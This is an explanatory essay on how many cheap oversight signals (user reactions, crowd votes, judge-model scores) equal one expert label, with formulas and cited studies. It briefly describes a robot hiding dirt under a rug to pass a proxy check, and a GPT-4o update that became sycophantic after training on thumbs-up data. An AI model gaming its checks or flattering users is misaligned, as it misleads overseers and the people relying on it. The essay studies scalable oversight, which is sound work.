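# How many cheap oversight signals equal one expert label: measuring the exchange rate

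## What it means for cheap signals to equal an expert label

Developers train and check AI systems using judgements of their outputs. Some judgements are careful and expensive, such as a pharmacist deciding whether a chatbot's answer about a medicine is safe. Others cost almost nothing, such as a user tapping a thumbs-up. The exchange rate between the two is the number of cheap signals that give the same result as one expert label, for a stated task, method and amount of data.

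Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Its users leave three million reactions a month. A pharmacist needs half an hour to check one answer, and the budget covers 300 checks. The company wants to know how often the assistant gives dangerous advice and to train a safer version. If a thousand reactions are as useful as one check, a month of reactions is worth 3,000 checks, ten times what the company can afford. But the reactions may be worth very little if users cannot recognise dangerous advice.

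The pharmacist's verdict is an *expert label*: a deliberate judgement of one item by a qualified person, which serves as the standard for measuring everything cheaper. A *cheap signal* is any less costly and less reliable substitute, such as a crowd worker's vote, the output of a rule, an AI judgement or a trace of behaviour. Traces of behaviour are *passive signals*, by-products of ordinary use that arise without anyone asking for a label: a click, an edit, a gaze, a follow-up message. (A thumbs-up is a borderline case, since the user presses the button in order to give a verdict.)

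Passive signals come in very large numbers. Microsoft says clicks on results pages have driven improvements in search engines since the early 2000s. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next action more than 400 million times a day, and that the company trains on which suggestions its users accept. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they turn users' responses to Cursor's coding agent into rewards. They track whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. They found the training objective so noisy that progress needed large batches.

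Companies already weigh cheap signals against expert judgement, usually without measuring how many of one equal the other. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional training reward. Small-scale trials suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the user signals and released the update. It then found that the model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and has since called the decision to launch it "the wrong call".

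### The origin of the question in scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called this difficulty *scalable oversight*, meaning the problem of training a system with limited access to the true objective. In its example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot cares about how happy they would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and it can pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposed using a "limited oversight budget" for a few evaluations of the true objective and otherwise relying on frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy. It also suggested an experiment in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its behaviour. The experiment would show the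 system its reward on a random 10% of attempts and test whether it learns nearly as fast as when it sees every reward.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a formal version in which our true preferences are a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) keeps both ideas, the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour at all.

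Exchange rates belong to the cost strand. They require someone who can reach the right answer given enough time, because the cheap signals are measured against that person's answers. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, deliberately return to the 2016 reading. In their example, experts can tell secure AI-written code from subtly insecure code, but having them do so often is too expensive.

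Developers have several ways to make more use of limited expert time. *Weak supervision* trains a model on labels from rules, databases or weaker models instead of labels that people assign one item at a time. *Active learning* lets the model or an algorithm choose which items to have labelled. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) applies a similar idea to labelling a whole data set, sending the expert the items on which a cheap AI prediction is least certain. *RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give responses that people prefer. It usually relies on a *reward model*, which learns from preference labels to predict which response people would choose. A *judge model* is a language model that scores another model's outputs in place of a person. Judge models are cheap and fast, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic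 errors among their faults, including sensitivity to prompt wording and answer position.

### Noise, bias and a worked example

Cheap signals have two kinds of error. *Noise* is random error, such as a user pressing the wrong button by accident, and it averages out as more labels come in. *Bias* is systematic error, either in the labels or in which items get them, and it does not average out. For example, users of the medicines assistant may prefer confident answers to correct ones, and users harmed by bad advice may never return to rate it.

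A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of labels it learned from. Take two invented curves. With n expert labels the error is 1/√n. With m cheap signals it is 0.05 + 2/√m. The 2 stands for noise, and its effect shrinks as m grows. The 0.05 stands for bias, and it stays put. Setting the two errors equal and solving for m gives

m = 4 / (1/√n − 0.05)²

To match 100 expert labels, which give an error of 0.10, the noise term has to fall to 0.05. That takes 1,600 cheap signals, or 16 per expert label. To match 225 expert labels, the noise term has to fall to about 0.017, which takes 14,400 cheap signals, or 64 per expert label. A model trained on 400 expert labels has an error of 0.05, which no finite number of cheap signals can match.

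| Expert labels | Error | Cheap signals needed | Average rate | Rate for the next expert label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 178 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1,600 | 16 | 32 |
| 225 | 0.067 | 14,400 | 64 | 256 |
| 361 | 0.053 | 577,600 | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| 400 | 0.050 | impossible | none | none |

The average rate is the total number of cheap signals divided by the number of expert labels they match. The marginal rate is the number of additional signals needed to match one more label, and here it is always higher than the average rate. Matching 225 expert labels instead of 100 takes 12,800 more signals, or about 102 for each of the 125 additional labels.

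A company that measured a rate of 16 signals per expert label in a pilot with 100 expert labels could easily assume that the rate stays constant. It would then collect 3,600 signals expecting the quality of 225 expert labels, but get the quality of 144.

Without the bias term, the rate is 4 at every size, and the average and marginal rates are the same. So a single number can describe a noisy but unbiased signal, at least on curves like these, while a biased signal has a different rate at every scale and, beyond some point, no rate.

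### Four readings of a rate

The rate in the example is a *horizontal gap*, a comparison of the amounts of data at which the two learning curves reach a chosen level of performance. Real curves are jagged, so the result depends on the level chosen. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, averaged the gap over a range of levels. They compared two ways of adapting a language model to a classification task, one with a written prompt and one without. They measured the area between the two curves within the band of accuracy that both covered, then divided it by the height of the band to get an average number of data points. The prompt was worth about 3,500 extra training examples on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, 282 on a smaller test of the same skill, and minus 424 on a test of word meanings, where it hurt performance. Their figure is a difference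 between two amounts of data and an exchange rate is a ratio, but the same method can be used for a ratio.

Dataset sizes read off learning curves are often imprecise. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) fitted 492 learning curves for small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and estimated how much data each needed to reach half its total gain. For a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for that amount spanned more than a factor of ten. If a paper reports an exchange rate of 16 without an interval, the true rate could easily be 5 or 50.

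When the aim is to estimate a quantity, such as the share of answers that are dangerous, the natural reading of the exchange rate is a *ratio of variances*. Variance measures how much an estimate would scatter if somebody repeated the whole exercise, and it is inversely proportional to the number of independent labels. If one reaction has four times the variance of one pharmacist's check, four reactions equal one check. The *effective sample size* of a data set is the number of randomly drawn expert labels that would give the same accuracy. In *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), flipping yes-or-no labels at random with probability η multiplies the effective sample size by (1 − 2η)². Flipping a quarter of the labels therefore leaves a quarter of the effective sample, which is one way to arrive at the 4 in the worked example. When cheap scores assist the experts instead of replacing them, the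 *sample efficiency factor* measures how many times larger the scores make the expert-labelled sample appear. If 300 checks plus the scores are as precise as 450 checks alone, the factor is 1.5.

Variance does not measure bias, so this reading is safe only after the bias has been removed, which requires expert labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a human-labelled calibration set to correct a judge model's scores, then works out when the corrected scores have lower variance than human labels alone. The advantage is largest when the true score is near one half, and it grows with the judge's accuracy.

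Most real projects use both kinds of data at once, so they need the *marginal rate of substitution*, the number of cheap signals that make up for removing one expert label from the mixture. Measuring it requires an experiment that swaps one kind for the other, because the two curves above each describe training on one kind alone. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) did this with a standard set of small photographs, replacing a growing fraction of the cleanly labelled images with r noisily labelled ones each. At r = 10, the model's performance rose as more images were replaced, so the rate over that range was below ten.

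Substitution rates and horizontal gaps can differ widely. In *How much is a noisy image worth?*, Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024) trained image generators on clean and corrupted pictures. They studied corrupted images rather than corrupted labels, but the same logic applies. On ImageNet, the error score (lower is better) was 1.41 with all clean images, 1.68 with 90% noisy and 10% clean images, and 5.32 with all noisy images. Replacing the first nine-tenths of the clean images one for one raised the error by only 0.27 points, so each noisy image was worth about one clean image. Replacing the last tenth raised the error by another 3.64 points, and the paper concluded that noisy images alone could not match clean ones at the sizes tried.

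The remaining reading is the *break-even price ratio*. The *price ratio* is the cost of one expert label divided by the cost of one cheap signal, and cheap signals are the better buy while the exchange rate is below it. If an expert label costs $40 and a cheap signal costs $1, the price ratio is 40. In the worked example, 100 expert labels then cost $4,000, and enough cheap signals to reach the same quality cost $1,600. For 225 expert labels, the costs are $9,000 and $14,400. The two costs are equal at about 187 expert labels, where the exchange rate reaches 40.

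van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, derive a buying rule of this kind for several sorts of corrupted data at once. Their bound on the error grows with a factor that measures how much correcting for the corruption inflates the loss, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Doubling the factor therefore quadruples the data needed. The rule is to multiply each source's price by the square of its factor and buy from the lowest first. It assumes a known corruption that the learner can mathematically undo, which is a lot to assume of a thumbs-up.

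### What a rate has to name

An early measurement of the exchange rate shows that the number means little on its own. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to rate the emotions in 100 news headlines. They found that, across all the ratings, averaging four workers' ratings was enough to agree with a panel of experts as well as a single expert did. At 3,500 crowd labels per dollar, that came to at least 875 "expert-equivalent" labels per dollar.

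But the rate was 2 for anger and 9 for surprise, and for fear even ten workers were not enough. Snow and colleagues then trained a simple program on the same labels. Training on a single crowd label per headline gave better predictions than training on a single expert's labels for five of the seven scales, including fear. They suspected that each expert had a strong personal slant, which labels from several workers dilute. For joy, however, seven workers had been enough for agreement, but ten were not enough for training.

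So an exchange rate should be stated with its task and purpose. Another purpose is ranking models, which requires only that the scores be in the right order. A judge model that adds five points to every model's score gets all the scores wrong but still ranks the models correctly, while one that adds five points only to long-winded models may also get the order wrong.

The exchange rate also depends on the model being trained. Mallen and Belrose found that, on a fixed labelling budget, smaller models gain more from label quantity and larger ones from label quality. The amount of data must also be reported with how the cheap labels are distributed, because four votes on one answer and one vote on each of four answers both count as four cheap signals. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found it better to label many examples once than a few examples repeatedly, provided the workers'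 quality is above a threshold and new examples are cheap.

### When the expert standard is wrong or divided

Expert labels are sometimes wrong, though everything so far has treated them as the truth. In another of Snow and colleagues' tasks, workers had to say which sense of the word "president" a sentence used. The majority disagreed with the expert label on one of 177 examples, by nine votes to one, and the majority was right. The expert label for that example was "head of a company", but the sentence referred to the Egyptian president.

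Disagreement among experts is harder to fix than a careless mistake. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) worked with doctors who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time. When a doctor graded the same image again later, the two grades matched 70.7% of the time. For their test set, the researchers used a committee of three retinal specialists who discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. One doctor's grade and the committee's consensus are both commonly called "an expert label", but the exchange rate will generally differ depending on which is used.

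The standard can also share the cheap signal's bias, and then comparing the two will not reveal it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judge models that favour long answers. The correction helped where human scores did not depend on length. On a set of machine-written summaries whose human scores rose with length, it made the judge worse at picking out the best ones, and the share the judge recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The scores do not show whether those raters were rewarding useful detail or length alone.

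The quality of an expert's labels also depends on effort, and experts can more easily skimp on effort when they have AI help. A pharmacist who approves whatever an AI assistant suggests, for example, is paid as an expert but provides only a cheap signal. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models labellers who may rely on such an assistant, so the quality of their labels depends on how their employer pays them. Its remedy includes planted tasks on which the assistant deliberately gives a wrong answer, to reveal which labellers are still checking.

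## Random errors: how many noisy labels replace one clean label

In the easiest case, the expert is always right, so every expert label is clean. A crowd worker answers the same yes-or-no question and gets it wrong with probability σ, whatever the item. The worker's errors are pure noise, and a short calculation gives the exchange rate.

Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. If the true answer is y, the worker says y with probability 1 − σ and −y with probability σ, which averages out to (1 − 2σ)y. A worker who is right 70% of the time has σ = 0.3, so the errors shrink the signal to 0.4 of its size. Dividing every answer by 0.4 restores the correct average, but it also stretches the random scatter. When the two answers are equally common, clean and noisy labels both have a variance of 1, because both are +1 half the time and −1 half the time. After the division, the noisy labels have a variance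 of 1/(1 − 2σ)². Averaging n independent labels divides the variance by n, so one clean label equals

1 / (1 − 2σ)²

noisy ones. That is 1.6 for workers who are right 90% of the time, 6.25 at 70%, 25 at 60% and 2,500 at 51%. At 50% the workers might as well toss coins, and no number of answers will do.

If workers who are 70% accurate answer "yes" 44% of the time, the corrected estimate of the true "yes" share is (0.44 − 0.30)/0.40, or 35%. A chance shift of one point in the raw share moves the corrected estimate by 2.5 points, so the corrected estimate has 2.5², or 6.25, times the variance of the raw share.

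These exchange rates hold if the two answers are equally common, the developer knows the error rate, and errors are independent and equally likely for both answers. Real projects often don't meet these conditions, and the exchange rate can then change a lot.

Suppose 2% of the medicines assistant's answers are dangerous. Clean labels for such a rare event hardly vary, but workers who are wrong 10% of the time wrongly flag a tenth of the safe answers. For estimating the share of dangerous answers, it then takes 8.2 of their labels to replace one clean label, compared with 1.6 when half the answers are dangerous. With 70%-accurate workers, it takes 68 instead of 6.25. Oversight often involves looking for rare failures, so the balanced-class rate will often understate how many noisy labels are needed.

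Using the wrong value of σ biases the estimate, and collecting more labels does not remove the bias. If the developer assumes an error rate of 30% when the truth is 25%, a true share of 35% is estimated at about 31%. Unequal error rates are easier to handle if the developer knows them. The divisor 1 − 2σ then becomes one minus the sum of the two rates.

Errors are not independent when one worker labels many items, because a strict or careless worker affects all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect using social media comments that workers had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They simulated a comparison between a good model and a copy with 30% of its responses randomly altered. Telling the two apart by accuracy took 500 labels when they ignored who had labelled what, and 2,500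 when they kept the batches and their raters together.

### Training on noisy labels

So far the aim has been to estimate a share. van Rooyen and Williamson apply the same correction to training. A model in training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Their *corruption-corrected loss* is a replacement that has the same average over noisy labels as the original loss has over clean ones. For labels that flip with probability σ, it is

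[(1 − σ) × loss against the given label − σ × loss against the opposite label] / (1 − 2σ)

The simplest loss is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. If σ is 0.3, a prediction that matches the given label now scores −0.75, and one that contradicts it scores 1.75. A prediction that is actually right matches the noisy label 70% of the time, so its average score is 0.7 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 1.75 = 0. A prediction that is actually wrong averages 1, so both averages are the same as they would be with clean labels.

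The method works for any corruption that a linear transformation can undo. This includes most cases where labels are missing or only narrow the answer to a few options. It does not work when different true labels would produce identical data, as when labels are assigned by coin toss.

With n clean labels, the guaranteed gap between the trained model and the best available one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With n noisy labels it also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it is larger by a constant factor, because the correction enlarges the largest possible loss. So noise of this kind changes the constant and leaves the speed of learning alone. If it takes six noisy labels to replace a clean one at a thousand labels, it also takes six at a million. (The theory mainly covers problems where clean learning proceeds at the 1/√n speed. For faster learning, van Rooyen and Williamson have only preliminary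 results.)

They also derive lower bounds, which limit what any learning algorithm could achieve. Their different bounds imply different exchange rates:

| Worker accuracy | Lower bound | Upper bound for right-or-wrong loss | Upper bound for any loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 3.06 | 6.25 |
| 60% | 5 | 9 | 25 |

The last column matches the variance calculation. The figures for right-or-wrong loss are lower partly because of how the loss is scored. If we subtract one half from the loss, so that a right prediction scores −½ and a wrong one +½, the same model is still best, but the factor at 70% accuracy rises from 3.06 to 6.25. These factors are constants in a learning guarantee, not measured exchange rates.

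The choice of factor can change which labels a developer should buy, because van Rooyen and Williamson's method multiplies each source's price by its factor and buys first from the source with the lowest product. Suppose a crowd vote costs 10 cents and is right 90% of the time, while a rule's label costs 1 cent and is right 60% of the time. With the any-loss factors, the products are 15.6 cents for the vote and 25 cents for the rule's label, so the developer should buy votes first. With the right-or-wrong factors, the products are 12.7 and 9 cents, so the developer should buy the rule's labels first.

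The guarantee for mixed data gives every label the same weight, however noisy it is. Under the any-loss factors, adding 100 labels of 60% accuracy to 100 clean ones makes that guarantee about two and a half times looser. If the developer instead gives each noisy label 1/25 of the weight of a clean one, the 200 labels are worth about 104 clean ones, so the noisy labels help slightly.

### Several labels per item, or more items

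Many developers ask several workers to label the same item and take the majority vote instead of correcting the loss. If each of three workers is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). For three workers who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

By the formula above, it takes 3.1 labels of 78.4% accuracy to match one clean label. At three votes per label, that is 9.3 votes, compared with 6.25 if each vote goes to a different item.

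| Worker accuracy | Votes per clean label, one vote per item | Three votes per item | Five votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 6.25 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| 60% | 25 | 34 | 37.5 |

Taking a majority of three votes per item always requires at least a third more noisy labels than using single votes. Part of the increase arises because majority voting treats a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous verdict. Averaging the three votes instead reduces the number of noisy labels needed to replace one clean label from 9.3 to 8.25, which is still more than the 6.25 needed with single votes.

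The table assumes that new items are free. This is nearly true of comments from the web, but each retinal photograph requires a patient. With 70%-accurate workers, three votes per item are better value when an unlabelled item costs at least about as much as one vote. With 90%-accurate workers, the item has to cost about four times as much as a vote, because there are fewer errors for the extra votes to fix.

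When every item in a fixed set needs a correct label, extra votes can only be used to label the same items again. The best-known exchange rate comes from this setting. Snow and colleagues found that it took an average of four crowd workers to match one expert at rating emotions in headlines. They collected ten labels per item on five language tasks, 21,690 labels in all, for $25.82. For the headlines, they measured how well one expert's ratings correlated with the other experts' ratings, then how well workers' ratings correlated with the experts'. Averaged over six emotions, the correlation was 0.58 for one expert, 0.42 for one worker, 0.59 for four workers and 0.67 for ten.

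The number of workers needed to match an expert depended largely on how close a single worker came to a single expert. For anger, one worker's correlation was 0.44 and one expert's was 0.46, and two workers were enough. For surprise, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.46, and nine workers were needed. Fear was an exception. One worker scored 0.42 against the expert's 0.71, a smaller proportional gap than for surprise, but ten workers still only reached 0.69. Shared errors among the workers would produce a ceiling like this, though ten labels per headline are too few to be sure.

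### Repetition in training

A training set does not need every label to be right, so the case for labeling each item several times is weaker, and it also depends on how the training method handles noise. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* presents an algorithm that can estimate how reliable each worker is even when each item has only one label. It trains a model on the raw labels and compares each worker's answers with the model's predictions. Workers who often disagree with the model are probably careless, so the algorithm gives their labels less weight and trains again. In the paper's experiments, two rounds were enough.

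According to the theory in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, one label per item is the best use of a large, fixed budget for yes-or-no labels when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. That threshold is conservative. In one experiment with photographs in ten classes, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed. Their average accuracy was only 28%, but one label per item still gave the lowest error with the paper's algorithm. With the same workers and budget, a more standard method, which judges workers by comparing their labels with one another, improved with five labels per item instead of one. When each item has only one label, that method has nothing to compare, so it treats every worker as perfect.

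Language tasks with real disagreement among labellers also favour single labels. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, gave themselves a budget of 12,000 labels, which they drew from data sets that already had several labels per item. They compared 12,000 items labelled once with 4,000 items labelled three times, using up to three models of different sizes on each of four tasks. Single labels won every time:

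| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, three labels each | 10,000 items, 1,000 suspect ones relabelled | 12,000 items, best available labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Replacing all 12,000 single labels with the best available ones added only 0.5 to 1.5 points (last column), so repeating labels could not have improved them enough to make up for losing two-thirds of the items.

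The relabelling column shows a compromise that worked better. Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 items once and trained a model on them. They then bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 items with the highest loss, since a large loss often means a wrong label. With one of the models on the sentiment task, 57% of the labels they flagged this way were wrong. Relabelling the high-loss items gave higher scores on all four tasks than relabelling 1,000 random items. The gains over single labels are small compared with the variation between training runs, especially for question answering, so the consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than any one score.

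When labels are noisy enough, though, relabelling the same items can work better than labelling new ones. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from randomly corrupted labels, without giving the network the noise level or correcting the loss. As the noise increased, taking a majority vote over repeated labels became more valuable, and at very high noise a network trained on single labels learned nothing. New items were also scarce in this experiment, because there were only 60,000 images and after one pass the network had already trained on all of them. But the researchers found a similar pattern in poker, where they could deal unlimited new hands. Networks trained on one random outcome per pair of hands improved faster at first but ended up worse than networks trained on a moderate number of outcomes per pair.

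### Repetition in comparing models

Evaluation often aims only to find out which of two models is better. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that labeling each item once is best for this goal on yes-or-no tasks, given a large enough budget.

Suppose one of two classifiers is more accurate by a margin ε, and the developer picks whichever agrees with more of the test labels. Only items on which the classifiers disagree affect the comparison, and on each of these the one that matches the label gains a point. If labels are right with probability q, the better classifier gains an average lead of (2q − 1)ε points per test item. Label errors don't change how often the classifiers disagree, so the spread of the lead stays about the same. The exchange rate for ranking is therefore roughly 1/(2q − 1)² when the margin is small, the same as for estimating a share.

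Taking three votes per item multiplies the average lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Using those votes to label three times as many items once each multiplies the ratio of the lead to the scatter by √3, or about 1.73. This comparison only suggests the result, which Dorner and Hardt prove with a longer argument. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically, including small test sets, and found no meaningful exceptions under their assumptions.

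The theorem covers only ranking. A classifier that is right 95% of the time scores 86% against labels that are right 90% of the time, so a developer who wants to know its actual accuracy has to correct for the noise or buy better labels. The result also assumes that unlabelled items are cheap and that label errors do not favour the worse classifier. If the worse classifier has trained on part of the test set and learned its label errors, adding more single labels can make the wrong choice more likely. Majority votes can then reverse the result. The question is still open for tasks with more than two possible answers.

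### When people's disagreement is part of the answer

On questions such as whether a comment is offensive, the developer may want to know how opinions divide. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of labels that would reliably distinguish a model from a degraded version of it. They simulated raters and models using answer patterns from five data sets. When they scored the models by accuracy against the most common answer, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five. When they scored how closely the models reproduced the spread of answers, the best number was between 40 and 240. They argue that the usual three to five labels per item come from research on training data, including Snow and colleagues' paper, and were never meant for evaluation.

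On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the design that needed the fewest labels to measure the spread of answers used 500, with 80 raters per item, so it covered only about six conversations. Six are enough in the simulation because the degraded model is worse on every item, but a real model might fail on only a few kinds of conversation, which such a small sample could easily miss.

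*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the number of raters needed per item depends on how models are scored. With 1,000 items, at least 25 raters per item were needed to distinguish two simulated models by their average distance from people's ratings. When the score instead counted the items on which each model came closer to those ratings, it was better to have more items and fewer raters per item.

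The 2026 simulations by Pandita and colleagues, which resampled real raters, complicate the advice on accuracy. One rater per item was still best for the toxic comments, but 40 were best for the chatbot conversations and 100 for a set of potentially offensive texts. This does not refute Dorner and Hardt, who keep the classifiers fixed. In the simulations, each model's answer was itself a vote among resampled people, so adding raters made both the models and the test labels more consistent.

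Spreading labels over many items can help even when the goal is to predict how a group will divide. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this on three data sets of emotion labels. On one of them, the first additional label for an item reduced the prediction error by 0.58 nats (a unit of information), and the second by 0.22. Spreading a fixed budget over many items beat concentrating it on a few in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of them.

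## Systematic errors: why a huge biased data set can be worth few expert labels

Random errors only raise the number of cheap signals a developer needs, but systematic errors limit how many expert labels those signals can be worth, however many the developer collects. In simple cases, we can calculate this limit.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, study the effect of adding plentiful, cheaper "surrogate" data to a small set of real data. In their simplest model, the task is to estimate d averages at once. Each real data point is a list of d numbers that scatter around the true averages with a variance of 1. Surrogate points scatter just as much, but around the wrong averages. The squared bias, B, is the squared distance between the true and wrong averages. An estimate's error is its squared distance from the true averages, and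 an estimate from n real points has an average error of d/n.

If the developer pools n real points with m surrogate points and treats them all alike, the error is

(m/(n + m))² × B + d/(n + m)

More surrogate data shrink the second term but push the first towards B. Suppose d is 10, B is 0.05 and the developer has 400 real points, which give an error of 0.025 on their own. Adding 1,000 surrogate points raises the error to 0.033. Adding a million raises it to 0.05, about the same as using surrogate points alone. But with only 100 real points, the error would start at 0.1, and adding 1,000 surrogate points would roughly halve it.

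### The ceiling on biased data

Weighting the two sources prevents the harm. The developer averages each source separately, then gives the surrogate average a weight of α and the real average a weight of 1 − α. The error becomes α²(B + d/m) + (1 − α)²d/n, and with the best choice of α it is

(d/n) × (B + d/m) / (B + d/m + d/n)

The second fraction is always below one, so the best weighting always beats using the real data alone. (If the surrogates are terrible, the best weight is close to zero.) Dividing d by this error gives the number of real points that would do equally well:

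n + d/(B + d/m)

The surrogates are therefore worth d/(B + d/m) real points, no matter how many real points the developer already has. As m grows, d/m approaches zero, so even unlimited surrogate data are worth at most d/B real points, which is 200 in the example.

| Surrogate points | Worth in real points | Average rate | Rate for the next real point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
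| 200 | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 6 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 196 | 51 | 2,601 |
| unlimited | 200 | none | none |

More noise slows the surrogates' approach to the ceiling of 200 real points but doesn't lower it. If each surrogate point had 6.25 times the variance of a real one, 1,000 of them would be worth 89 real points instead of 167, but an unlimited number would still be worth 200.

For a single share, such as the medicines assistant's share of dangerous answers, the variance of one expert label replaces d. If 2% of the answers are dangerous, that variance is 0.0196. Suppose the company estimates the share from user reactions and gets 3%. The squared bias is 0.0001, so the ceiling is 196 pharmacist checks. Three million reactions a month would therefore be worth less than the 300 checks the company can already afford.

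The best weight depends on B, which the developer usually doesn't know, but any weight between zero and twice the best one still helps. With 400 real and 1,000 surrogate points, the best weight is 0.29, so anything up to 0.59 is an improvement. Pooling all the points equally gives the surrogate data a weight of 0.71, which is why it does harm. The developer can try several weights and keep the one with the lowest error on real data held back from training. This uses up expert labels, and with only a few of them the choice of weight will be unreliable.

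The order of training also matters. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) analyses a linear model that learns from one example at a time. When cheap data make up a fixed share p of a shuffled training set, an error proportional to p² times the squared mismatch remains, however much data of both kinds is used. Training on the cheap data first and the real data second removes this persistent error, because the cheap data then only determine where the second stage starts. They help exactly when training on the real data from that starting point gives a lower expected error than training on the same data from the original one.

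### Predicting the value of surrogate data from small pilots

For models more complicated than an average, Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law, a formula that predicts error from the amount of data. It uses the excess error, meaning the error above the lowest achievable level. Let E(n) be the excess error after training on n real examples alone and S(m) the excess error after training on m surrogates alone. S∞ is the floor that S(m) approaches with unlimited surrogates. For a mixture, the law predicts an excess error of about

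α²S∞ + [α²(S(m) − S∞)^(1/β) + (1 − α)²E(n)^(1/β)]^β

The exponent β describes how fast the error falls as data accumulate. When β is 1, the law reduces to the formula for averages.

To fit the law, the developer trains models on real subsets of several sizes and fits a curve of the form A + C/n^β to their errors. The developer then does the same with surrogate subsets, still testing on real data. The first curve levels off at the lowest achievable error, and the gap between the levels of the two curves is S∞. With these values, the developer can predict the error for any n, m and α, choose the best α, and work out how many surrogates to buy. None of the fitting requires a model trained on a mixture. (Language-model developers use a related method to choose their mix of training text. According to *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), they usually train small and medium-sized models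 on many mixtures and fit a formula to the results.)

Jain and colleagues tested the law on classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads as surrogate data. In the Rotten Tomatoes experiment with a small neural network, training on a well-weighted mixture consistently beat training on either source alone, while adding surrogate data without weighting sometimes made the results worse. The law predicted the errors well across different weights.

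Subject matter can be a poor guide to how biased a surrogate is. On a film-review task, the fitted floor S∞ for a simple classifier was 0.148 with the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and 0.101 with the Goodreads book reviews, so the book reviews were less biased. With the neural network, the floor for Rotten Tomatoes fell to 0.095, so a floor measured with one model may be wrong for another.

Small errors in the estimated floor can also produce large errors in the exchange rate. Surrogates alone can match real data only up to the n at which E(n) equals S∞. Halving the floor doubles that n when β is 1, but multiplies it by 13 when β is 0.27, as it was for the simple classifier.

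In the image experiment, the real data were photographs in ten classes, and the surrogates were photographs from a set with no classes in common. A network trained on 10,000 images from the same pool as the real training data assigned each surrogate to one of the ten classes, although none belonged to any of them. The law still predicted the error of the mixtures well. But when n was small, the surrogate labels carried information from many real labels that n did not count, which probably made the surrogates look more valuable than they were.

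Jain and colleagues call the law an empirical approximation. For instance, it assumes the same β for both sources, but they often found somewhat different values. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) also notes that theories of mixed data tend to rest on strong assumptions, such as data with a bell-shaped distribution. A developer should therefore train on at least one real mixture before spending much money based on the law's predictions.

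### Bias in who responds

A data set can be biased even if every label in it is correct, because some items are more likely than others to get a label. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, breaks the resulting error into three factors. When we use the average answer in a sample to estimate the average in a population,

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

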